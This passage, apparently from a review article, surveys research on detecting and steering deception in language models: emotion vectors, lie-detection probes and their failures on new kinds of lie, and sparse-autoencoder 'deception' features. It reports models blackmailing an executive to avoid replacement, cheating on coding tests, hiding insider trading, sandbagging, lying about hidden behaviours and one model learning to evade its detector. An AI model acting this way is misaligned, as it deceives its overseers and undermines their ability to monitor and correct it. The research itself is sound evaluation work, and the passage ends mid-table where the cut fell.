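The evidence that overlap caused the improvement is also mixed. In two of the models, the activations for "you" and Bob became more similar across the layers that the researchers first measured. In Gemma this measure stayed at 0.527, although deception had fallen by 90 points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured a different part of each layer, the attention output, and found more overlap there. But they chose this measure only after the first showed no change in Gemma, and some increase was to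 be expected because the training had directly increased overlap in the attention output of one layer.

The benefit did not always extend to new situations. In a scenario about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7 per cent of the time. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simplified and suggest testing models that conceal their intentions over longer periods. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), a later paper inspired by the method, calls it "primarily intuition-driven" and points out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent the self and which represent others.

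### Emotion vectors that do change behaviour

Steering with emotional concepts can work, despite the weak results for empathy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found much larger effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

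The resulting vectors responded to the meaning of a situation, not just to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" vector was more active when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the dose in an otherwise identical message was 1,000 milligrams.

The researchers then steered the model in a test where it learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5 per cent of the activations' typical size, raised this to 72 per cent. Subtracting that vector or adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. Steering with the "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text.

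The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so the increase did not come from adding just any emotion, or even any negative one. With the "angry" vector, blackmail rose and then fell as the dose increased, because a very angry model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. A researcher who counted only blackmail would have mistaken the fall for better behaviour.

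These effects may have been so much larger than those in the empathy studies because the model was more capable and the researchers had far more examples for each vector. The outcome may also have mattered, since a model that blackmails in 22 per cent of trials can change in either direction, and blackmail is easier to recognise than a slightly warmer tone. No one has yet compared these explanations using the same vectors, models and outcomes.

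The "loving" vector is the closest to empathy. In the researchers' tests, adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. For example, when a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and ways to test the belief. With the "loving" vector added, the model called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint healing and hope. A developer who added the "loving" vector to make a chatbot more caring could therefore make it less honest.

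Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors do not show that the model feels anything, that the particular stories probably still have some influence on the vectors, and that emotions are only one cause of behaviour such as blackmail. They studied a single model, and for the blackmail tests they had to use an early version because the final one recognised the scenario as a test too often. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next piece of text, including a user's or a fictional character's, so a high reading for "desperate" does not mean that the model is in a lasting state of desperation. In the commentary *how emotions affect llms*, Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotions in biological brains.

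The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe to distinguish 15 emotions on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention their feelings. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy was between 39 and 83 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

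## Probes for honesty and deception, and whether they work on new kinds of lie

A lie detector that has learned the quirks of its training dialogues could be dangerous, whereas the same fault in an emotion probe is a nuisance. This is because developers most want to catch kinds of lie they have never seen and have no training examples of.

### What a lie detector might be detecting

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident. If the statement is false because the chatbot's records are wrong, the chatbot is only mistaken. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, so the chatbot is lying only if it internally represents the car as having been in an accident. The definition does not require an intention to mislead, so it also covers a chatbot that says false things it believes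 are false while playing a crooked salesman at the user's request.

A chatbot can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by remarking that the last owner never reported an accident. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are not false. A probe that tracks falsehood has no falsehood to detect in such a reply.

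Researchers often obtain lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe may also learn to recognise the instruction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting an instruction to pretend to be dishonest before both true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies, because the user expects falsehoods after that instruction. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked only whether the model was defying the user's expectations would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55. By Cooney's definition a true statement cannot be a lie, so this is not a failure to detect lies in the usual sense, but it does show that the instruction changes the probes' outputs for the same kind of statement.

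### Truth directions and early objections

In 2022 Collin Burns and others tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the method. Researchers write pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and train a probe to give each a number between 0 and 1. If *p* is the number for the plain statement and *q* the number for its negation, the penalty in training is

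(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term penalises pairs that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertain pairs such as 0.5 and 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that outputs 1 and 0 has none. Burns's probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate, but only 62 per cent on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the design most chatbots now use.

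But a probe can also avoid the penalty by outputting 1 for every plain statement and 0 for every statement that contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probe did roughly this when they rebuilt the method on a Llama model. At one layer, its average output was 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones, and its accuracy at classifying statements as true or false was 57 per cent.

Probes that learned from labelled statements had trouble with negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann's best probe classified 83 per cent of statements about science correctly, but only 41 per cent of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same reversal in early layers but good results in middle layers, so better probes can avoid this particular failure.

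Levinstein and Herrmann's wider objection is harder to answer. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and on those statements a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" could score about the same as one that tracks "true". Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes, because information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make good forecasts by reversing his tips, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs.

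*Representation Engineering* shifted attention from the truth of statements to the honesty of the speaker. It compares a model's activations under a prompt that requires a process, such as lying, with its activations under a reference prompt that does not. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* describes the resulting detector, which averages the probe's scores across layers to rate each word as the model writes it. The post also points out that researchers often validate such detectors on data closely related to the training data. This can hide serious failures on other data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA that beat simpler methods there by nearly 20 percentage points but was close to guessing on some other datasets.

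### How to train a deception probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three others published the most influential recent deception probe in 2025, and Cooney and colleagues have since rebuilt it. The training data are simple facts, such as "Comets are icy celestial objects that orbit the sun". The researchers remove the last five words and run the rest, "Comets are icy celestial", through the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. They record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens (words or word fragments) and train a linear classifier on them to distinguish the two conditions.

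Only the instruction differs between the two conditions. The other words are the same, so the probe cannot rely on vocabulary or tone. But the model has not yet said anything false. The probe therefore learns to distinguish a model instructed to lie from one instructed to be honest, and it may or may not respond when a model lies without being told to.

Goldowsky-Dill's team tested the probe on quite different material. Some tests used role-play, and others used sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. In another, a model acts as a share trader, uses an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classifies this last test as spontaneous deception.

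The probe scores every token of a reply, and the reply's score is the average. The researchers run the probe on replies to ordinary requests, where the model has no reason to lie, and set a threshold that only 1 per cent of those replies exceed. With 2,000 ordinary replies, the threshold would fall between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The detection rate is the share of lies that score above the threshold.

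Goldowsky-Dill's team reported a detection rate of at least 96 per cent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold at the top 1 per cent of individual token scores pooled across all ordinary replies, instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-play test to 73.2 per cent. The corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be higher, and the original must have falsely flagged more than the intended 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

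The original paper had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original paper also found that probes can react to scenarios about deception, not just to deception itself.

The corrected rate would still be impressive if it held for other lies, but rare lies would be hard to find. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 replies, the probe would flag 73 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only about one flag in 15 would be correct. Oxytocin research produced false findings in the same way, because few of the hypotheses it tested were true.

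### Lies that probes rank backwards

In November 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and others released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies generated by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Its seven datasets cover different reasons for lying. Al Zami and colleagues list the benchmark's scores for a probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B alongside scores for their own probe, which uses the same method at layer 40, the middle of the network. Both probes were trained only on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions.

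| What the model does | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a false trait, such as being human, to convince a user | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| States a falsehood on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

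The probes did well on lies that resemble their training data and, at one of the two layers, on some lies that don't, but neither layer worked for every kind of lie. At layer 20, false denials of knowledge scored lower than honest replies in 88 per cent of comparisons. Moving to layer 40 corrected this but reversed the ranking for insider trading. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which kind of lie to expect in order to choose the right layer. A researcher who picked the best layer for each test after seeing the results would be repeating what oxytocin researchers did with moderators.

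A high AUROC does not guarantee that the probe catches any lies, either. At layer 40, it had an AUROC of 0.936 on the false denials but flagged none of the 139 at the benchmark's threshold. Suppose honest replies about hazardous topics score around 1, lies about them score around 2, and the threshold from ordinary conversations is 3. The probe would rank the lies above the honest replies but flag none of them.

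A probe can also easily respond to the wording of the false denials. Of the 139 lies, 125 are some version of "I do not know", compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without looking inside the model.

Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from role-played characters, some who hid what they knew and some who were candid. With the threshold taken from ordinary conversations, it flagged 88 per cent of the false denials and 95 per cent of the honest ones, but no honest reply that claimed knowledge. It was therefore detecting denials, much as the blood tests done without extraction detected proteins other than oxytocin.

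The researchers then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The role-play direction scored 0.712, no better than many random directions, the best of which scored 0.733. The ordinary probe at layer 40 scored 0.779, and a direction made by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer did about as well, at 0.793. There seems to be some signal beyond the words, but the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so the topics could account for it. The direction made from answerable and unanswerable questions also beat the random ones clearly in Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the comparison had only 34 lies.

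### Changing the training lies, the layer and the method

A probe may need to learn from more varied lies than a single instruction produces. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai added to the training data 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at one-fifth and two-thirds of the model's depth. For comparison, they trained a probe on half of each test dataset and scored it on the other half. These comparison probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

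| What the model does | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer | Trained on the same dataset, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false trait | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column suggests that the model's activations do contain information that separates these lies from honest replies, but the probes had not learned to use it. More complex probes hardly helped. The best averaged 0.48 across the tests and layers, compared with 0.47 for the simplest. In a separate test on Gemma-2-27B, probes that read SAE features did about as well as probes that read the activations directly. The best type of lie to train on varied with the test and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never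 the best. The team did no significance tests, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

The study also reports the share of lies that scored above the probe's default threshold, and these figures can mislead. At the later layer, the simplest probe caught 76 per cent of the wrong answers to hazardous questions, which sounds useful. But with an AUROC of 0.31, a lie outscored an honest reply in only 31 per cent of pairs. That happens at least whenever the lie is above the threshold and the honest reply below it. If *f* is the share of honest replies above the threshold, then

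0.76 × (1 − *f*) ≤ 0.31,

so *f* is at least 0.59. The probe must have flagged most of the honest replies too.

The wording of the replies is a simpler explanation for the very low scores on false denials than Moustafa and colleagues' interpretation, that models represent fabrications and safety-related denials in opposite ways. In the Llama data, a detector that treated every "I do not know" as honest would score 1 − 0.916 = 0.084, close to the benchmark probe's 0.12. The researchers could test this explanation in Mistral by comparing only replies with identical wording.

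In a September study, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for the part of the activations that carries over to new kinds of lie. They trained a probe on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill's study. The probe scored 0.874 when the trader had to confirm its story, 0.706 on the trader's original report, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets scored about 0.94 and 0.95 on the two trading tests and 0.87 on sandbagging.

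Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. For each test, they searched for a small set of components that worked well, using labelled examples from that test to choose the set but only role-play examples to train the probe. With about 15 components, the score rose to 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained features that were useful for these tests, mixed with features that worked only for role-play.

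A developer facing a new kind of lie would have no labelled examples of it to help choose components. The researchers therefore had a language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other situations. The 19 components it rated highest raised the report score to 0.881, most of the way to the best result, but raised the sandbagging score only to 0.662. This use of descriptions is promising because the researchers checked them against new data instead of just attaching them to the components. But the study used one model and one source of training lies, and the test on the trader's confirmation was too easy to separate the methods.

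### One truth direction or many

Some researchers conclude from such failures that models have no general representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had nearly perpendicular directions. Ying and colleagues object that cosine similarity, the usual measure, counts every activation equally, including those that barely vary. For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) look almost opposite, with a cosine similarity of −24/26, or about −0.92. But if the second activation is the same for every text, both directions rank all texts identically. When the team adjusted for how much the activations vary, similarity predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the usual measure).

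In Llama-3.3-70B, their probes transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched to the user's answer.

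These replies were probably not all lies. A person who changes an answer after hearing from someone with a PhD in mathematics may be deferring to an expert, and so may a model. Some of the supposed lies could therefore be sincere mistakes, which a good lie detector should not flag.

When the researchers trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on every one. They reasonably conclude that some direction separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, across all these cases. But the probe had seen training examples of each kind, so its success does not show that it would catch a kind it had not seen, and the researchers warn that new types of deception may still escape detection. Steering with this general direction slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, whereas most of the narrower directions slightly increased it. As with empathy,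 the direction was better for detection than for steering.

### What probes add to reading the text

The case for probes is stronger than the worst results suggest. A probe can help distinguish a lie from a mistake, which an outside reader often cannot do. Cooney and colleagues gave models trivia questions that they normally answered correctly, using 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They compared Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe with GPT-5.5 Pro, a strong language model that read the transcripts without the initial prompt. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.50.

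| Model | Probe | Language-model reader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probe did far better than the reader on the first two models, which answer without writing out their reasoning, although the reader's strict cut-off may explain part of the difference. The last two models do write out their reasoning, and reading it worked at least as well as the probe. That advantage would disappear if a model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the probes tended to work better in more capable models.

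Probes can transfer widely among instructed lies. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts did better on exam-style questions than probes trained on such questions. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though only in models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. Al Zami and colleagues' layer-40 probe scored 0.971 on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that Llama had written under unfamiliar prompts.

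Better training data also helps. In Al Zami's tests on Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.850 on the one left out. Most of the remaining shortfall came from false denials of hazardous knowledge, and without that dataset the average was 0.915. Training on more than 3,000 of Llama's own lies and honest answers, instead of instruction pairs, raised the average on the benchmark from 0.778 to 0.878.

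More variety does not always help, though. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes a separate probe for each type of deception, but the probe for a given type was among the best three on that type in only 8 of 16 cases. When Cooney and colleagues tried the same team's more varied training data, balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in one Qwen model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in another, and the median across models fell slightly.

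The probes did much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately failing at mathematics in English, and to deny it when asked. Median balanced accuracy for Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The median for another probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

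The probes may have failed because training changed how the models represent lies, or because these kinds of lie are harder to detect. To find out which, the researchers told an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret instead of training it to. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe still performed at chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had weakened it. Training a model directly against a probe's output can also change what the probe measures, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found with a model that learned to evade its detector.

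### How researchers know that a model lied

Researchers can't add a known amount of deception to a model the way a laboratory can add oxytocin to a blood sample, so they have to infer what the model believes, usually from its answers when it has no reason to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a typical rule from Liars' Bench that counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it answered wrongly on a statement it otherwise gets right.

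That rule is sensible for simple facts, but for harder questions the supposed facts may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked the hazardous questions behind two of the benchmark's datasets, using a model that does not refuse dangerous requests. The model judged 20 per cent of the official answers to be wrong and another 10 per cent of the questions to have several correct answers or none. In the dataset of wrong answers given under pressure, it disagreed with the answer marked correct for 13 per cent of Llama's honest replies and 34 per cent of Llama's lies. The model can make mistakes too, but spot checks by hand found a similar error rate.

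Such errors limit how well any detector can appear to do. If 34 per cent of the labelled lies were really honest, and all the honest labels were right, a perfect detector would score

0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83,

because it could not rank the mislabelled replies above the other honest ones. Some of the poor results on this dataset may therefore be the fault of the labels.

Another problem with models trained to lie is that the training may have changed what they believe. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They tested some by asking for translations into French, where the user's gender can affect the grammar. The Liars' Bench model whose secret was that its user was male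 treated the user as male only 49 per cent of the time. One of Cooney's own models, which reason in writing before they answer, used the secret in 78 per cent of cases.

Asking a model whether it lied is also unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B, which much of this research depends on, answered 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions by confessing to hidden habits that nobody had trained into it.

Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief it was hiding. This gives much better evidence of lying, but it favours detectors that read the reasoning and leaves out every lie that the reasoning does not reveal. The problem is partly circular, because anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by another method. As a result, tests of lie detectors will tend to contain lies that are easier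 to detect than the ones developers most need to catch.

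## Features labelled "deception" and what their activity shows

A probe for lying needs labelled examples of lying, and good ones are hard to get. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without these labels. A researcher can then search its features for ones named "deception" and track their activity while the model runs. The reliability of this method depends on how accurately the names describe the features.

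### How a feature gets its name

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have another language model do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second model 40 short passages with the active words marked, and asked for a brief description. They then scored the description by giving it to a language model with 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not, and testing whether the model could tell the two sets apart.

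A feature's name depends on which passages are used to describe it. Descriptions based only on the strongest activity were concise and specific, but fitted weaker activity less well. Including activity of every strength made the descriptions cover more cases, but they were sometimes too broad to be useful. For example, a feature might be most active in confessions of adultery and weakly active whenever somebody mentions a private matter. A name based on its strongest activity would refer to adultery, although the feature usually responds to more ordinary private matters.

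Scoring does not solve this. *DECODE* (2026) points out that active passages alone cannot show that a description is specific, so researchers add inactive ones, usually at random. But random text contains few passages that fit the description but do not activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds to talk about secrets. Of 100 active passages, 70 also involve deception, such as affairs and spying, and 30 do not, such as passwords and surprise parties. Of 100 random inactive passages, two involve deception. A scoring model that relies on the name "deception" will classify 70 + 98 = 168 of the 200 passages correctly, or 84 per cent. The name scores well, even though "secrets" would be more accurate. To distinguish the two, researchers would need passages about secrets without deception, and about deception without secrets.

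Some published labels are wrong. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects SAE features, described one feature as responding to instructions for web development. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that features selected for reasoning often respond to words that merely accompany it. Some researchers therefore treat labels only as hints. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), for example, calls its own labels "brief interpretability anchors".

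### From an active feature to a deceptive model

Even if a "deception" feature is accurately named, its activity does not show that a model is deceptive. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack discussed this kind of reasoning in brain imaging in 2006, calling it reverse inference. If a brain region is active whenever people are afraid but also at many other times, its activity does not show that a person is afraid.

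Suppose that a feature is active in 80 per cent of a model's deceptive replies and 20 per cent of its honest ones, and that 5 per cent of replies are deceptive. Among 1,000 replies, 50 are deceptive, and the feature is active in 40 of them. It is also active in 190 of the 950 honest replies. The probability that a reply is deceptive, given that the feature is active, is

40/(40 + 190) ≈ 17 per cent.

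When the feature is active, the probability that a reply is deceptive more than triples from 5 per cent, but five out of six of these alarms would be false. The same feature would look much better in a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, where 80 per cent of the alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct in ordinary use, the feature would have to be active in only about 4 per cent of honest replies.

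The labelling procedure measures neither the 80 per cent nor the 20 per cent. It shows what texts were about when the feature was active, not whether a model was deceiving anyone. A novel about a swindler can contain many words about deception without deceiving anyone, and a competent liar avoids the subject. Oxytocin measurements have the same problem, since even an accurate high reading would not show that a woman trusts the people around her. Her oxytocin might be high because she is breastfeeding.

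### Lies without active deception features

In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026), some features were related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, and the researchers could steer the model with features. This made it plausible that developers could one day watch for deception directly, provided the deception features are active when the model itself deceives someone.

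In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game of hidden roles. Each model read a record of earlier rounds in which it was the secret leader of a minority party. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. It could tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and possibly win. All 38 models lied at least once.

When Gemma 2 lied, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most cases. The only one that was reliably active was labelled "secrecy in interactions". But the game is about secrecy, so this feature might be just as active in a player who tells the truth. Researchers would have to compare its activity in lying and honest players before treating it as a sign of lying.

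The team also tried to stop Llama-3.3-70B from lying by steering more than 100 deception-related features, but it still lied. In a version of the game with animal teams, the model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was secretly the leader of the Slugs. By contrast, steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

These results are preliminary because each model had between two and 30 trials. The prompt also told the models to play ruthlessly, in a game where bluffing is an accepted move. A feature that tracked betrayal might stay inactive during a bluff at poker.

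DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with 149 prompts about insider trading. Without using labels, they found that SAE activity separated replies in which the model made the trade from refusals. But the features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", as expected when only one group contains trades. They classified the replies by whether the model traded, not by whether it lied about trading, so the result provides little evidence about deception.

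### Suppressing "deception" and claims of consciousness

Another experiment on Llama-3.3-70B found a large effect from features with similar labels. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. In each trial they steered two to four features, chosen at random from a set with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model answered that it was conscious in 96 per cent of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16 per cent when they amplified them.

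If the model were pretending when it claimed to have experiences, amplifying the deception features should have produced more of those claims. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences, although they say that this is not direct evidence of consciousness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. They take this as a sign that the features affect honesty in general.

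The result is surprising only if the labels are right. One feature is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". A model that conceals its artificial nature should present itself as more human, but amplifying this feature made the model deny being conscious. The label may accurately describe the texts that activate the feature but not how the feature affects what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model write words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it.

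Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, suggest that the features may track compliance with the training that comes after a model's initial training on text, when chatbots often learn to deny being conscious. If so, suppressing the features would give the model a new belief rather than reveal a hidden one. Kaiser and Enderby asked Qwen3-32B 51 questions about whether it was conscious or had experiences. It gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.16, and their most reliable truth probe gave 0.09, so there was no sign that the denials were lies. But they did not first tell the model to focus on its own focusing, and a probe trained on questions with known answers may not work on questions about consciousness.

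Berg and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by steering the same features on violent, sexual and political prompts, where training also restricts what chatbots say. They saw little change. This is evidence that the steering doesn't loosen trained restrictions in general, but denials of consciousness could depend on different features from refusals of violent requests.

A model might also copy how people describe themselves without representing this as a performance. Berg and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. *The state of AI consciousness research* similarly suggests that suppressing deception may bring out "an absorbed human habit of claiming consciousness".

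The TruthfulQA scores are inconclusive because they compare suppression with amplification, and amplification may simply have made the model worse at answering questions. A better test would steer features with unrelated labels by the same amount. The controls that Berg and colleagues describe instead changed the prompt or the subject.

Their set also included a feature called "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues steered what appears to be the same feature in the same model at higher strengths, and the model still lied. If it is the same feature, steering it affects the model's statements about consciousness but not whether the model lies in a game. That would be strange for a feature that represents deception.

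### A deception circuit made of secrets

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (July 2026), Lim, Leow and Chia looked for groups of features that produce deception together. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, while a transcoder uses a dictionary of features to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. This lets researchers trace how features in early layers influence features in later ones.

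The team gave 100 prompts to Qwen3-4B, a small model. A typical prompt contained a random key, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. The researchers counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the key. This is a strange use of the word, because a model that answers "I can't tell you that" has kept a secret without deceiving anybody.

The feature names fit secrecy better than deception. Of the 112 entries in the published list, 29 are named just "secret" and only two contain the word "deception". None of the ten features that occurred most often has "deception" in its name. One feature appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality", and two others appear twice each, so the list contains 108 different features. The researchers started from words such as "private" and "hidden" and kept features that changed a reply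 when steered, so it is unsurprising that they found features for secrecy.

They then steered the ten most common features together.

| Steering | Withheld keys that the model now revealed | Revealed keys that the model now withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 100% | 0% |
| Up | 50% | 21% |

Steering the features down had the effect the label predicts. Steering them up should have made the model more secretive, but it also made the model reveal half of the keys it would otherwise have withheld. The researchers changed each feature by five times its original activity. A change that large may simply have disrupted the model's ability to follow the instruction.

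The team used a permutation test to check whether the ten features had more effect than others. This kind of test repeats an experiment on random groups and counts how many have as much effect as the chosen group. The team drew the random groups from its own list of deception features, so the test can show that the common secrecy features have more effect than the rarer ones, but not that secrecy features have more effect than unrelated features, such as those for punctuation.

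The reported *p*-values are also smaller than such a test can produce. Lim and colleagues claim that two features, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", play a central role. Steering this pair down made the model reveal all the withheld keys, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features. Even if the chosen pair ranked first of the 29, the smallest possible *p*-value would be 1/29, or about 0.034, but they report *p* < 0.001. For the ten features, which they compared with 100 random groups, the minimum is 1/101, or about 0.01.

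The experiment is still reasonable evidence that some of these features help the model keep a secret when told to. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from leaking passwords might find that useful, but using the same features as a lie detector would be a mistake.

### What steering can show about a label

Steering provides causal evidence that a feature affects a model's behaviour, but it does not show what the feature represents. Inferring a feature's label from the behaviour it changes is therefore still reverse inference. Suppose that one feature represents secrecy, another the word "not" and a third the instruction in the prompt. Suppressing any of them might make the model reveal a key, and a researcher who measured only that outcome could call all three "deception". Lim's list includes several features for negation.

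In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues distinguished the features that a truth probe reads from those that drive a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

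They then removed 16 features at a time.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
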